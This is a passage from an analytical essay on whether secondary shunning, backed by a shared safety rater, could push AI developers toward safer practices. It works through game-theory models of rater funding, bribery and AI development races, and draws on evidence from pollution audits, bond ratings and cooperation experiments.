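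The paper's solution is to collect the fee first and label anyone who hasn't paid "nasty". Players then help only those who are both good and nice, so a non-payer gets no help however well he behaves. Once payers are common, they can stay common as long as the gain from helping one another, *b* − *c*, is large enough compared with the fee, *k*. In the paper's example, *b* is 1.5, *c* is 1 and *k* is 0.3, so the fee uses up more than half of that gain. Even so, payers take over in about 61.5% of the possible starting mixtures.

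That leaves players who pay the fee themselves but still help people who don't. Sasaki and colleagues find that such players can spread by chance, although their preliminary results suggest that occasional errors put them at a disadvantage. In commerce they would probably do better than strict payers, who lose a sale each time they refuse a customer. A cloud provider that had paid the rater would be reluctant to turn away a hospital chain that hadn't, so the rater would have to count serving a non-payer as an offence too.

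### A compulsory levy

Kessinger and Plotkin calculate how large such a payment could be. In their model everyone uses Stern Judging, so without a shared rater, opinions diverge until nobody cooperates and everyone earns nothing. With a single rater who errs with probability *μ*, each player earns (*b* − *c*)(1 − *μ*) per round, so a rational player would pay at most that much to have the rater. With the Swiss stakes and a 5% error rate, the maximum is 1.9 francs per round.

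The levy rate *r* is the share of this maximum that the rater collects. If *r* is 0.1, each player pays 0.19 francs a round, and 1,000 players provide a salary of 190 francs.

The rater catches each evader with probability *δ* per round and gives him a bad rating. Other players then refuse to help him, which costs them nothing in the donation game. Kessinger and Plotkin prove that evasion by otherwise cooperative players can't spread if *δ* is greater than the levy rate *r*. At a levy rate of 0.1, the rater needs to catch only slightly more than one evader in ten per round. An evader saves 0.19 francs, but a 10% chance of losing 3.8 francs' worth of help costs him 0.38 francs on average.

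Evaders who also never help anyone are less dangerous, because they usually have a bad rating already. By the same formulas, even if nobody checked who had paid, they could invade at these stakes only if the levy exceeded 80% of the maximum.

The AI case differs because shunning leaves the companies poorer, so trade alone would give them no reason to fund a rater. They would pay because they valued safety, or because others would shun them if they didn't.

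The second motive could raise plenty of money. Suppose the rater needs 50 million dollars a year and 1,000 companies share this equally, so each owes 50,000 dollars. If a company caught evading the fee would lose 30 million dollars of trade, catching one evader in 500 is enough to make paying the better choice. But this levy works like the tribute in Basu's kingdom, because companies would pay it whether or not the rater was any good.

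### What it costs to buy a rater

Kessinger and Plotkin add bribery to Radzvilavicius and colleagues' model of a rating panel. Audits catch a bribed rater with probability *β* per round, and he then loses his salary for that round. He will therefore accept any bribe larger than *β* times that salary.

Consider a player who never helps anyone, doesn't pay the levy, and bribes the rater every round. He always has a good rating, so he collects *b*. The bribe costs him *Nβr*(*b* − *c*)(1 − *μ*), where *N* is the number of players. An honest player keeps (1 − *r*)(*b* − *c*)(1 − *μ*) after paying the levy. Honest players can't be better off, however large *b* is compared with *c*, unless

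*Nβ* > 1 + *μ*/(*r*(1 − *μ*))

With a 5% error rate, *Nβ* must exceed about 1.5 if *r* is 0.1 and about 6.3 if *r* is 0.01. A poorly funded rater is easier to bribe because he has a smaller salary to lose.

Meeting this condition guarantees only that bribery fails at some ratio of benefit to cost, which may be very high. With the Swiss stakes, where *b* is only twice *c*, the requirement is much stricter.

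| Levy rate (*r*) | Minimum *Nβ* at any stakes | Minimum *Nβ* at the Swiss stakes | Required chance of catching a bribed rater, with 1,000 players at the Swiss stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 12.1 | 1.2% |
| 0.01 | 6.3 | 111.5 | 11.2% |

Some bribers pay only after the rater has caught them evading the levy. A higher levy helps against these bribers only if *δNβ* is greater than 1. Otherwise it takes more from honest players than it adds to the cost of bribery.

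Splitting the same budget among several raters doesn't raise the total cost of bribing them, because each earns less. A tolerant panel could even be cheaper to corrupt, since a briber would need to buy only one member, which weakens the earlier case for such panels.

Kessinger and Plotkin assume that all players have the same amount at stake, and they suspect that inequality would make corruption worse. In the AI case, the cloud provider would have far more at stake than the assessor. Buying a good rating while serving the developer would gain it 10 million dollars a year. An assessor who earns 300,000 dollars a year and has a 10% chance of being caught would, by the model's logic, accept a bribe of 30,000 dollars. Even if getting caught cost thirty years' salary, the assessor would accept 900,000. No plausible salary would close that gap, so the scheme would need a much higher chance of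 detection or a harsher penalty, such as prison.

Secondary shunning also gives the rater more power, which may attract bribes. Nautilus' *Why Anti-Corruption Strategies May Backfire* describes an experiment by Muthukrishna and colleagues in which 274 people played a game about contributing to a common pool. A leader could punish members who contributed too little. Contributions fell by 25% when members could bribe the leader. Leaders with stronger punishments were about twice as likely to accept bribes as leaders with weaker ones.

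Kessinger and Plotkin treat *β* as fixed, but people may stop auditing a rater that seems honest. In *Social evolution leads to persistent corruption*, Lee, Iwasa and colleagues (2019) model umpires who either fine cheats or take bribes from them. Players can pay to find out which kind of umpire they have, and leave if they don't like the answer. When most umpires are honest, players save money by not checking, which lets corrupt umpires spread again. Cooperation then breaks down until enough players resume checking.

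In one set of simulations, honest umpires outnumbered corrupt ones by about 2.15 to 1 over time. Corruption never disappeared for good, but it declined more readily when information about umpires was easy to get. An AI safety scheme should probably fix its audit budget in advance, because members will be most tempted to cut it after several years without a scandal.

### Auditors who don't depend on the polluter

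The Indian state of Gujarat has required some of its most polluting factories to undergo outside audits since 1996. The factories hired and paid the auditors, who visited three times a year and sent pollution readings to the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, and an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row.

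In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in their sample, would have cost about 40,000. Auditors often seemed to be skipping the measurements and making up the results.

The researchers randomly placed 233 of 473 factories under a new auditing system for two years. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these checks more closely earned more.

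Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a pollution reading met the standard. Some worked under both systems at once and reported higher readings where the new rules applied, so the difference didn't come from hiring more honest people. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly at the dirtiest factories.

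This is good evidence that a rater's incentives matter, but it doesn't show how much central payment contributed on its own, because the researchers changed everything together. Nor does it clearly confirm that better-paid raters are harder to corrupt. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost auditors about 26,000 rupees more, while their average pay rose by only 21,000. The extra money probably helped mainly by letting auditors afford to take the measurements. Some false reporting also continued, as 39% of auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, against 14% of the repeat measurements.

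Google DeepMind and OpenAI's offers to pay their outside testers resemble Gujarat's old system. Under a version of the new one, developers would pay into a common fund, the fund's managers would choose the evaluator, and a second team would repeat some of the tests. This would be harder than checking factories, because another engineer can repeat a pollution reading, while evaluators may disagree about what a dangerous model would look like. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms to choose from in the first year. Far fewer organisations can evaluate a leading AI model, so the same evaluator would repeatedly assess the same developers and might hope to work for them later.

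### Ratings paid for by borrowers

An independent rater may also learn less than one paid by the company it rates. Bond issuers usually pay the agencies that rate their bonds, which gives the agencies a reason to be generous but may give them access to private information.

Standard & Poor's switched from charging investors to charging issuers in July 1974, four years after Moody's. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds between 1971 and 1978. Before the switch, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's. Afterwards its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, where the issuer probably paid a higher fee or had more to gain from a better rating.

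Even a shift of a fifth of a category would probably lift xAI from an F to a D- on the AI Safety Index, where grades are about 0.3 points apart.

Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, interprets the higher ratings differently. He finds that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults after the change, and that their more optimistic ratings predicted higher profits. He suggests that working for the issuer gave them better information. Both readings could be right, since an agency could learn more about its clients and still favour them a little. Such information might matter more for AI than for bonds, because outsiders see so little of a developer's internal testing. A legal right of access would give evaluators this information without making them depend on the developer for their income.

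Keeping a rating private may make the problem worse, because outsiders can't easily check a grade they never see. Bloomberg Law's *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Mask Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026) reports on a study that found unpublished credit ratings systematically understate risk. One rating agency, KBRA, rejects the finding, according to Insurance Business' *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper*.

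### Dealing in secret

Even an honest, well-funded rater can judge only the deals it finds. The breakaway blocs described earlier trade openly with the developer, but a single cloud provider might hide its dealings by renting machines to an obscure reseller, which would then rent them to the developer.

Suppose the reseller keeps *m* of the provider's profit, and the rater has a probability *d* of discovering the deal and tracing it to the provider. If the rater makes no other mistakes, refusing is the better choice only when

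*d* × *V* > *g* − *m*

With *g* at 10 million dollars, *V* at 30 million and *m* at 2 million, *d* must be above about 27%. If the provider uses its own shell company, it saves the reseller's cut, and *d* must be above one third. The rater also has to find out who owns the shell. If it discovers 60% of such deals but identifies the owner in only half of those cases, the provider's expected loss is 9 million, and it comes out ahead by taking the developer's 10 million.

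The shell company itself loses almost nothing from a bad rating. It has no other customers, so its *V* is close to zero, and its owner can replace it.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies this problem on the early internet, where anyone could shed a bad reputation by choosing a new name. In its model, players meet at random and either cooperate or cheat. If everyone treats newcomers well, a player can cheat, change his name and be treated well again. Players can prevent this by making newcomers "pay their dues", meaning that established players sometimes cheat newcomers until they have built up a record.

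Dues are unfair to real newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does much better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. If newcomers replace a tenth of the players each round, dues use up about 5% of the possible gains from cooperation.

They also consider an entry fee for each new name, but a fee high enough to deter rich players could keep poor ones out altogether. Similarly, a deposit large enough to outweigh a $10 million deal would shut out most honest start-ups that resell AI. They prefer an identifier that each person can get only once, and they show that this is possible without revealing the person's real name.

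### Who can hide

A large AI developer couldn't escape a bad rating by changing its name. It would have to keep its engineers, data centres and models, and its old partners would recognise them. A small laboratory might escape this way, particularly if it had few customers and rented all its computers.

The developer could still buy through shell companies, as companies do to evade government sanctions. This should work best for purchases that are small or leave little trace, such as datasets and consultants' time. Investors could also hide their involvement by investing through a fund. Large amounts of computing power are harder to conceal because they need buildings and a lot of electricity, and someone has to deliver and maintain the machines.

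Customers can hide much more easily. A company could buy access to the developer's models through a small subsidiary or a reseller, and the payment would look like any other software expense. If the rater exposed the reseller, another could take its place. Some customers wouldn't know they were dealing with the developer, because a software vendor might build the developer's model into a product without saying so. They would be in the same position as the Chamar host. A scheme that penalised customers would have to make vendors disclose which models their products use.

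New resellers also complicate the earlier advice to give unrated companies the benefit of the doubt, because it would reward the trick Friedman and Resnick describe, taking a new name to escape a bad reputation. The rater could require new companies to name their real owners and suppliers before giving them a good rating, and apply any bad rating to the owner as well. Companies have less need for anonymity than members of an online AIDS support group, one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, so a register of owners could serve the same purpose as their once-only identifiers.

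The register would still miss some owners, and the rater couldn't examine every software contract. With a limited staff, the rater would probably catch more hidden dealing by watching the largest sales of chips and computing power than by trying to find out who uses the developer's models.

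## Whether lost business makes a developer safer

If the rater finds those sales and the sellers stop making them, the developer loses some business. But the scheme is meant to make development safer, and whether it does depends on how the developer responds. The developer could become more careful to win its partners back, or carry on as before with fewer of them.

### A race with a prize at the end

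*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this choice as a race between two developers. The race takes *W* steps, and at each step a developer chooses to be safe or unsafe. Being safe costs *c* and moves it forward at speed 1, while being unsafe costs nothing and moves it at a higher speed, *s*. At each step the two share a market worth *b* in proportion to their speeds. The symbols *b* and *c* therefore no longer have their donation-game meanings. The first to finish also wins a prize *B*, which they split if they tie.

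At each step, customers find out with probability *f* that a developer is unsafe and don't use its products, so it earns nothing from the market in that step. If it is unsafe throughout the race, there is a probability *p* that a disaster wipes out everything it has earned. Leaving aside the prize and the disaster, the payoffs at each step are as follows.

| Developer's choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
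|---|---|---|
| Safe | *b*/2 − *c* | (1 − *f*)*b*/(*s* + 1) + *fb* − *c* |
| Unsafe | (1 − *f*)*sb*/(*s* + 1) | (1 − *f*²)*b*/2 |

When customers desert one developer, its rival takes the whole market, so lost business rewards the careful as well as punishing the careless.

Suppose the prize is so large that market income hardly matters. Two unsafe developers finish *s* times as fast as two safe ones but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*, so both would do better by being safe if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival. Against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, it wins three times the share that a safe developer does. Safe development therefore spreads only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

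When *s* is 1.5, these limits are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, both developers gain by taking the risk, and above 0.78, the danger alone makes them careful. Between the limits, both would be better off if both were safe, but unsafe development spreads anyway. More competitors make this worse, because the upper limit rises to 0.94 with five developers and, by the same formula, to about 0.97 with nine, the number on the latest AI Safety Index.

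### Losing customers and losing speed

The table below uses the paper's usual figures, with *c* at 1, *b* at 4, *s* at 1.5 and *B* at 10,000, and a 40% chance of disaster. It gives average earnings per step in a short race of 100 steps and a long race of a million steps. In the "shunned" columns, customers always find out about unsafe work and refuse to buy.

| Developer and rival | Short race | Short race, shunned | Long race | Long race, shunned |
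|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | 51 | 51 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Unsafe against safe | 91 | 90 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Safe against unsafe | 0.6 | 3 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Unsafe against unsafe | 46 | 45 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

In the short race, an unsafe developer that loses every customer still earns 90 against a safe rival, more than the 51 it would earn by being safe. In the long race, the prize is too distant to matter, and an unsafe developer that loses its customers earns almost nothing.

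Han and colleagues also tried a version in which customers stay away for many steps after a developer is caught once. The longer absence made no difference in a short race, but in a long race it had the same effect as catching the developer every time. This is encouraging for a scheme whose bad ratings last.

Suppliers have more influence over a short race because they can slow a developer down. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, a second paper by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), models a race in which safe developers can slow an unsafe rival but also slow themselves, for example by refusing to share or collaborate with it. A strong enough penalty works even if it slows both developers equally. If it stops both, the unsafe developer never reaches the prize, and safe development can spread throughout the middle zone.

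By the same arithmetic, an unsafe developer with *s* at 1.5 has to lose more than a third of its speed before a safe rival overtakes it. If it loses slightly less than that, it still takes the whole prize, and the upper limit of the middle zone falls only from 0.78 to 0.67. Once the loss exceeds a third, the safe rival wins and being unsafe doesn't pay at any level of risk. One cloud provider's departure might therefore achieve very little if the developer can replace most of the machines it loses.

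These models treat speed and market income as separate, but real developers pay for computing power partly out of sales. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned sale of shares, illustrates the sums involved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly 800 billion dollars and its cash at 131 billion, about a sixth as much. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's customers can leave at any time. A developer in this position could lose speed fairly soon after losing customers, although its cash would delay the slowdown for some time.

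Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as also telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. A developer that believes this has reason to see itself in a short race, and might accept losing many customers to stay in it. But *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that most existing models assume the winner takes all, and that AI development need not work that way. If several developers can prosper at once, ordinary customers matter much more.

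### Penalising risks worth taking

Below the middle zone, where *p* is under 0.33 in the example, developers earn more on average if they all take the risk. In their study of incentives, Han and colleagues found that penalties make developers careful there too if they hurt the target a lot and the punisher only a little. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Rewards that speed up safe developers don't have this effect, but in the middle zone they usually reduce unsafe development less than penalties do.

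*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes punishing only developers who promise to be safe and then break the promise. In the paper's simulations, this avoided over-regulation and usually left less unsafe development in the middle zone than punishing all unsafe developers did. A rater could try something similar by marking developers down mainly for broken commitments.

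A developer could then escape the penalty by promising nothing. In the paper's main version, refusing to pledge doesn't benefit a developer in the middle zone because developers that are willing to pledge also become unsafe when a rival refuses, which would be a dangerous way to enforce AI safety.

Over-regulation may also be less of a worry than these papers suggest, because they measure welfare by what developers earn. With a 20% chance of disaster and the figures above, two unsafe developers in a short race earn more than two safe ones. But that advantage disappears if the harm to outsiders from each disaster exceeds about 3,500, which is less than the 5,000 a developer gets from sharing the prize. The public's losses from a serious AI accident could easily exceed what the developer stood to gain.

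### News coverage as a penalty

Customers can't leave an unsafe developer until they hear about it, and many would hear from the news. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models populations of developers and users. Developers earn the same from every sale but pay extra to make a product safe. Users gain from safe products and lose more from unsafe ones, but can't tell which is which. They can adopt everything, adopt nothing, follow free news that is right half the time, or pay for careful reporting that is right with probability *q*.

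Only the users who follow careful reporting give developers a reason to be safe, because the others are equally likely to buy either kind of product. If these users make up a share *x* of the total, their payoff table implies that safety pays when

*x* × (2*q* − 1) × value of a sale > extra cost of safety

This condition has the same form as the cloud provider's, with 1 − *q* as the rater's error rate. In the paper's main example, a sale is worth 0.4, safety costs 0.1 and careful reporting is right 90% of the time, so at least 31% of users must follow the reports. If safety cost 0.2, at least 63% would have to follow them.

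When nearly all products are safe, users tend to stop following careful reporting because they save money by ignoring it and adopting everything. Developers then cut corners, users return to the reporting, and the cycle repeats. Some populations never reach this cycle. Of the more than a million starting mixtures da Fonseca and colleagues tried, 38.6% ended with every developer unsafe and nobody using AI. Populations recovered from this state in simulations where people occasionally tried a new strategy at random. *Trust or Check?* (2026), which models repeated dealings between users and developers, finds that stronger penalties also help and that weak enforcement lets unsafe development persist.

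Developers pay attention to their public image. Anthropic lists its chief executive's reputation among the risks to its business, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But da Fonseca and colleagues' media model leaves out harm to others, and its users avoid unsafe products only to protect themselves. Users might leave a chatbot after news that it gives dangerous medical advice, but most would have no selfish reason to leave after news that a developer's agents broke into another company's systems. Secondary shunning would have to give them that reason.

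### A concentrated industry

A scheme to restrict a developer's access to computing power would have few suppliers to recruit. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) puts Amazon's share of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure at 26% in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft's at 19% and Google's at 16%. A developer that all three refused would have to rent from the providers that make up the other 39% of the market or build its own data centres. These figures cover all cloud services, so the shares may differ for the machines that train AI.

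Some developers are now large cloud providers themselves. SpaceX, which bought xAI earlier this year, has 3% of the market, and Anthropic has 2%. xAI got an F on the July Index, but it could probably keep training models if all three of the largest providers turned it away. Chip makers would have more power over it, but they could refuse only new sales, so xAI would keep the processors it already owned. Shunning xAI would also mean shunning SpaceX, and some SpaceX customers would have trouble finding another company to launch their satellites.

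Several of the main suppliers are also investors. Amazon and Google have put billions of dollars into Anthropic and rent it computing power, and Microsoft has done the same for OpenAI. If such a supplier cuts the developer off, it loses the contract and lowers the value of its own stake in the developer, so its *g* is larger than the contract alone would make it. But an investor can also press for changes in private, which might make refusal unnecessary. Google also competes with Anthropic, so it could have reasons to refuse that are unrelated to safety.

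Concentration may make it easier to influence the developers themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) model the race on networks where a few developers have many rivals and most have only a few. Unsafe development was much rarer on these networks than when every developer competed with every other, or when each had the same number of rivals. The researchers suggest that intervening with a few well-connected developers could change how the rest behave. In the model, these are developers whose success others copy, so the result supports focusing on the leading AI companies more than on Amazon's cloud business.

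### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models limit what shunning can do. A company that has downloaded one can run it on its own machines without paying or contacting the developer. If the developer later gets a bad rating, the company has no contract to end, so the developer loses no income from this user.

The rater could count using the model as dealing with its developer. But such use would be very hard to check inside a private data centre, and penalising it would hurt the user more than the developer. Watching the cloud companies that offer the model to others would be easier, but a bad rating would still come too late to recall the copies already in use.

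The developer needs chips, engineers and money to train its next model, so suppliers and investors keep some influence over it. Losing paying customers could make it more willing to give that model away, since it would have less revenue to protect.

Open-weight models could also help the scheme by giving customers of an unsafe closed developer an alternative, which would lower their *g*. But the alternative might be no safer, because open-weight models did worst in the tracker that Whitehead describes.

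### Losing the careful customers first

Shunning could even make a developer more careless. The customers who care most about safety would probably leave first, and those who remained might never ask about it. The developer would also have less money and might be tempted to cut its safety team, which brings in few sales directly.

Suppose a developer takes in 100 million dollars a year, 40 million of it from customers who follow the safety rating, and a proper safety programme would cost 15 million. If the programme is certain to keep those customers, it is worth the money. Once they have left, it is worth the money only if the chance of winning them back is above 37.5%. If they have signed long contracts with a rival, the developer may do better to cut the programme and sell to customers who don't mind a poor rating. The threat of losing business works best before customers leave. After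 that, it works only if they are ready to return once the developer makes the changes the rater asked for.

An experiment offers some evidence that falling behind encourages risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a version of the race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them forward one and a half and brought a larger immediate payment. The winner got a prize, but a winner who had made unsafe choices could lose everything, with a maximum chance of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

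The researchers had predicted that people would be safer when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. In an exploratory analysis, they found that players were more likely to be unsafe when they were behind or when their opponent had just been unsafe.

This gives the objection only modest support. The effect of falling behind applied when both players had just chosen safely, and it was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. A shunned developer is closer to a player who had just been unsafe against a safe opponent, and for those players the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Unlike a shunned developer, the players also had no customers to win back.

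A more careless developer may still do less harm if it has less computing power. If shunning halved a developer's computing power but made it 50% more dangerous per unit of that power, the total danger would fall by a quarter. This is a good argument for cutting off its chips and cloud services, but a weaker one for refusing to buy its products, because a developer with patient investors could keep training the same models and sell them to buyers who care less about safety.

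## Experiments with people and with language models

The calculations so far assume that everyone applies the scheme's assessment rule. Researchers have tested whether people apply similar rules in games played for small sums of money. People fairly readily excuse justified refusals and shut out offenders when they can see the relevant information. There is much less evidence that they penalise anyone who keeps dealing with an offender, which secondary shunning also requires.

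### Excusing a justified refusal

In *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001) put a secret accomplice who refused every request for help into each of 23 groups of seven. Under Simple Standing, refusing to help him shouldn't have hurt anyone's reputation. But participants who refused him were themselves refused almost as often as Image Scoring predicts, and much more often than Simple Standing predicts. They seem to have expected this, because they compensated by refusing others less often.

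Milinski and colleagues suggest that keeping track of excuses takes too much memory. To decide whether Anna was right to refuse Ben, an observer must know whether Ben had refused somebody, whether he had an excuse, and so on back through the game. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* points out that one missing fact can make this judgment impossible, whereas a long record of helping looks much the same if an observer misses a few decisions.

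Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation-based cooperation*, gave people less to remember. Their 160 participants played 100 rounds in groups of ten. A donor could give up 200 points so that the recipient gained 250, and 300 points were worth one euro. Before choosing, the donor saw the recipient's last three decisions. In 12 of the 16 groups, the donor could also click on one of those decisions to see what the recipient had known when making it.

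Donors often requested this information, mostly about refusals, which accounted for 62.5% of requests when the information was free and 87.5% when it cost 5 points. Donors then tended to help people who had refused someone selfish and to turn down people who had refused someone helpful.

The two experiments probably got different results because they presented the information differently. Donors in Swakman and colleagues' experiment could see the excuse on the screen when they needed it. A safety rater could do something similar for the hospital chain by publishing a list of companies that had ended contracts because of a rating. Anyone checking the chain's record would then see why it had left its cloud provider.

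### Helping the wrong person

Simple Standing only needs people to excuse someone who refuses to help a bad person. Stern Judging also needs them to think worse of someone who does help a bad person, and Swakman and colleagues found that this second reaction was much weaker.

Suppose a donor looks into one of the recipient's refusals. By the paper's estimates, the recipient's chance of getting help can be about 60 percentage points higher if the person he refused had given nothing in the last three decisions than if that person had given every time. If the donor looks into one of the recipient's gifts, whom he gave to matters less. Giving to someone who never gave, rather than to someone who always did, lowers his chance by at most about 25 points.

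Only one participant showed a statistically clear habit of judging gifts in this way. The test could have missed others, because it required at least five requests about gifts and most people seldom made any. Their lack of interest is also a problem for secondary shunning, because a bank that never asks whom its cloud provider serves can't penalise the provider for its choice of customers.

If the provider's customers reacted as strongly as the donors who looked into a gift, at most a quarter of its other business, or 7.5 million dollars, would be at risk. The provider earns 10 million dollars from the developer, so it would keep the contract.

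Customers might be harsher than this. A donor who helps a selfish stranger gives up 200 points, which looks generous even if unwise, whereas a cloud provider that serves an unsafe developer does it for profit.

People in the same group also judge by different rules. Gaudeul, Keser and Müller (2019) show in *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity* that several strategies coexist in their model whenever cooperation is stable. More than 75% of participants in their experiment played one of the strategies the model predicts. In Swakman and colleagues' experiment, the most common type of participant ignored context and looked only at how often the recipient had given. These participants helped 81% of recipients who had given all three times and 4% of those who had refused all three times.

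That is a very strong response to a simple record, and a rater could use it. Customers wouldn't need to find out whom the provider serves or judge it themselves, because the rater would apply Stern Judging for them and publish the result. It is still an open question whether customers would take a bad mark for serving the wrong developer as seriously as one for selfishness.

### Shutting people out

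The best evidence that exclusion works comes from *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups* (Feinberg, Willer and Schultz, 2014), in which 216 people played three six-round games in groups of four that changed every round. Each player received 10 points per round and decided how many to put into a common fund. The experimenters doubled the fund and shared it equally among the four, so players got back only half a point for each point they contributed.

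In the basic game, nothing else happened. In the gossip game, players could send a note about one of their partners to that person's next group. In the third game, the new group could also vote to exclude one member for the round, and two votes were enough.

| Game | Average contribution over six rounds (maximum 60) | Trend over the rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 17.5 | Falling |
| Gossip | 29.8 | Falling |
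| Gossip and exclusion | 42.9 | Rising |

Contributions were highest in the third game, even though players spent 15% of their rounds excluded and those rounds counted as zero contributions. People who had been excluded gave 2.9 points more when they came back than before their exclusion, while the others raised their contributions by only 0.3 points over the same period. Groups never excluded their highest contributor. Exclusion lowered earnings at first, but by the last round groups in this game earned the most.

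This gives some reason to think a developer might reform after losing its partners. But a player who returned from exclusion joined three new people and could start contributing at once. A developer may need a year or more to fix its safety programme, and its old suppliers may have signed with somebody else by then.

Excluding a cheat also didn't lower the other members' earnings. When a group shut someone out, the experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.5 instead of 2. If the other three each contributed all 10 points, they earned 15 points apiece whether they excluded a person who gave nothing or let him stay. By contrast, a cloud provider that drops an unsafe developer loses 10 million dollars. The experiment also tested only direct shunning, not secondary shunning, because no one was penalized for voting to keep a cheat.

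*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes another experiment, which resembles Panchanathan and Boyd's model of a shared project followed by mutual aid. Groups of six alternated between contributing to a common fund and helping one another individually. Players who hadn't contributed to the fund got less help in the next round, and contributions stayed high. After round 16, the experimenters told some groups that there would be no more rounds of helping. Players in those groups could no longer lose help by not contributing, and their contributions collapsed.

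### Punishing people who don't punish

The bank is more like someone who sees an offence and does nothing about it. Researchers usually study such people by adding stages to a common-fund game. After contributing, players can pay to reduce one another's earnings, and in a later stage they can respond to how others used that power.

Kiyonari and Barclay's *Cooperation in social dilemmas* (2008) reports three experiments of this general type. Participants didn't punish people who had failed to punish, and they didn't reward those who had punished. They also didn't think better of punishers, even when the non-punishers were clearly unwilling to use sanctions to support cooperation. In a talk summary, *Punishing non-cooperators doesn't yield a solution to the problem of cooperation*, Kiyonari calls voluntary second-order punishment "very rare".

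Other experiments found some punishment of this kind, but also much that had the opposite effect. In Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman's *Can second-order punishment deter perverse punishment?* (2006), the extra punishment stage discouraged players from punishing high contributors, which some people do for no obvious reason. But players also misused the extra stage, and overall contributions and earnings rose only slightly, and not by a statistically significant amount.

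*Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment* (Denant-Boèmont, Masclet and Noussair, 2007) separated the motive of punishing people who failed to punish others from the motive of taking revenge on punishers. Players acted on both, and revenge lowered contributions by more than punishing non-punishers raised them. With five rounds of unrestricted punishment, players contributed less than with one round and ended up poorer than if nobody had cooperated. Nikiforakis (2008) also found that cooperation fell when punished players could retaliate.

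Revenge isn't always so destructive. Fu, Ji and colleagues found in *Punishment Can Support Cooperation Even When Punishable* that cooperation improved as much with higher-order punishment as with a single stage. Higher-order punishment seems to work better when players know the full history of who punished whom and anyone can punish anyone. But Fu and colleagues found no evidence that people punished others for failing to punish, which Axelrod's metanorm requires. Mathew (2017) describes the evidence on this kind of punishment as mixed, and notes that many participants punish the enforcers instead.

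I therefore wouldn't expect many customers to leave the bank just because it had stayed with its cloud provider. It would take more than ordinary disapproval to make them leave.

Secondary shunning might work better if participants had an assigned duty to shun. *When do we punish people who don't?* (2019) gives the example of a boss who could be fired for failing to punish employees who break the rules. A bank that had signed a pledge to drop condemned suppliers would be more like that boss than like a bystander, and other signatories might feel entitled to hold it to its promise.

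A shared rating could also limit revenge. The players in these experiments had no such rating to show which punishments were justified. Suppose the bank leaves and the provider retaliates by refusing ever to serve it again. Under Stern Judging, refusing a well-rated customer is an offence, so the provider's rating would fall a second time. But a company can take revenge in ways that are hard to prove, such as quoting the bank a higher price.

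### Rewards get more support

Kiyonari and Barclay's participants were much more willing to enforce rewards. They rewarded people who had rewarded cooperators, and they punished people who hadn't. According to Kiyonari's summary, second-order rewards were common enough to cover the cost of giving the original ones.

In commerce, rewarding one provider can be almost the same as penalising another, because a contract given to one is lost to the other. If customers moved contracts worth 12 million dollars in annual profit to providers that had dropped the developer, our provider would gain 2 million by dropping it too. Customers might find it easier to favour responsible providers than to punish irresponsible ones, even if they moved the same contracts in both cases.

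But customers can no longer offer extra business as a reward once every provider has dropped the developer, because there is no irresponsible provider left to take it from. They then have to be ready to punish a provider by moving their contracts if it goes back to the developer.

### Language models as players

Language models can now make purchases and negotiate on people's behalf, so how they treat one another's reputations may matter too. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had eight models play the donation game and told each agent to maximise its own long-run payoff. No two agents met more than once, and only the donor and recipient could see what the donor did. In the gossip version, the recipient then sent everyone a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to criticism.

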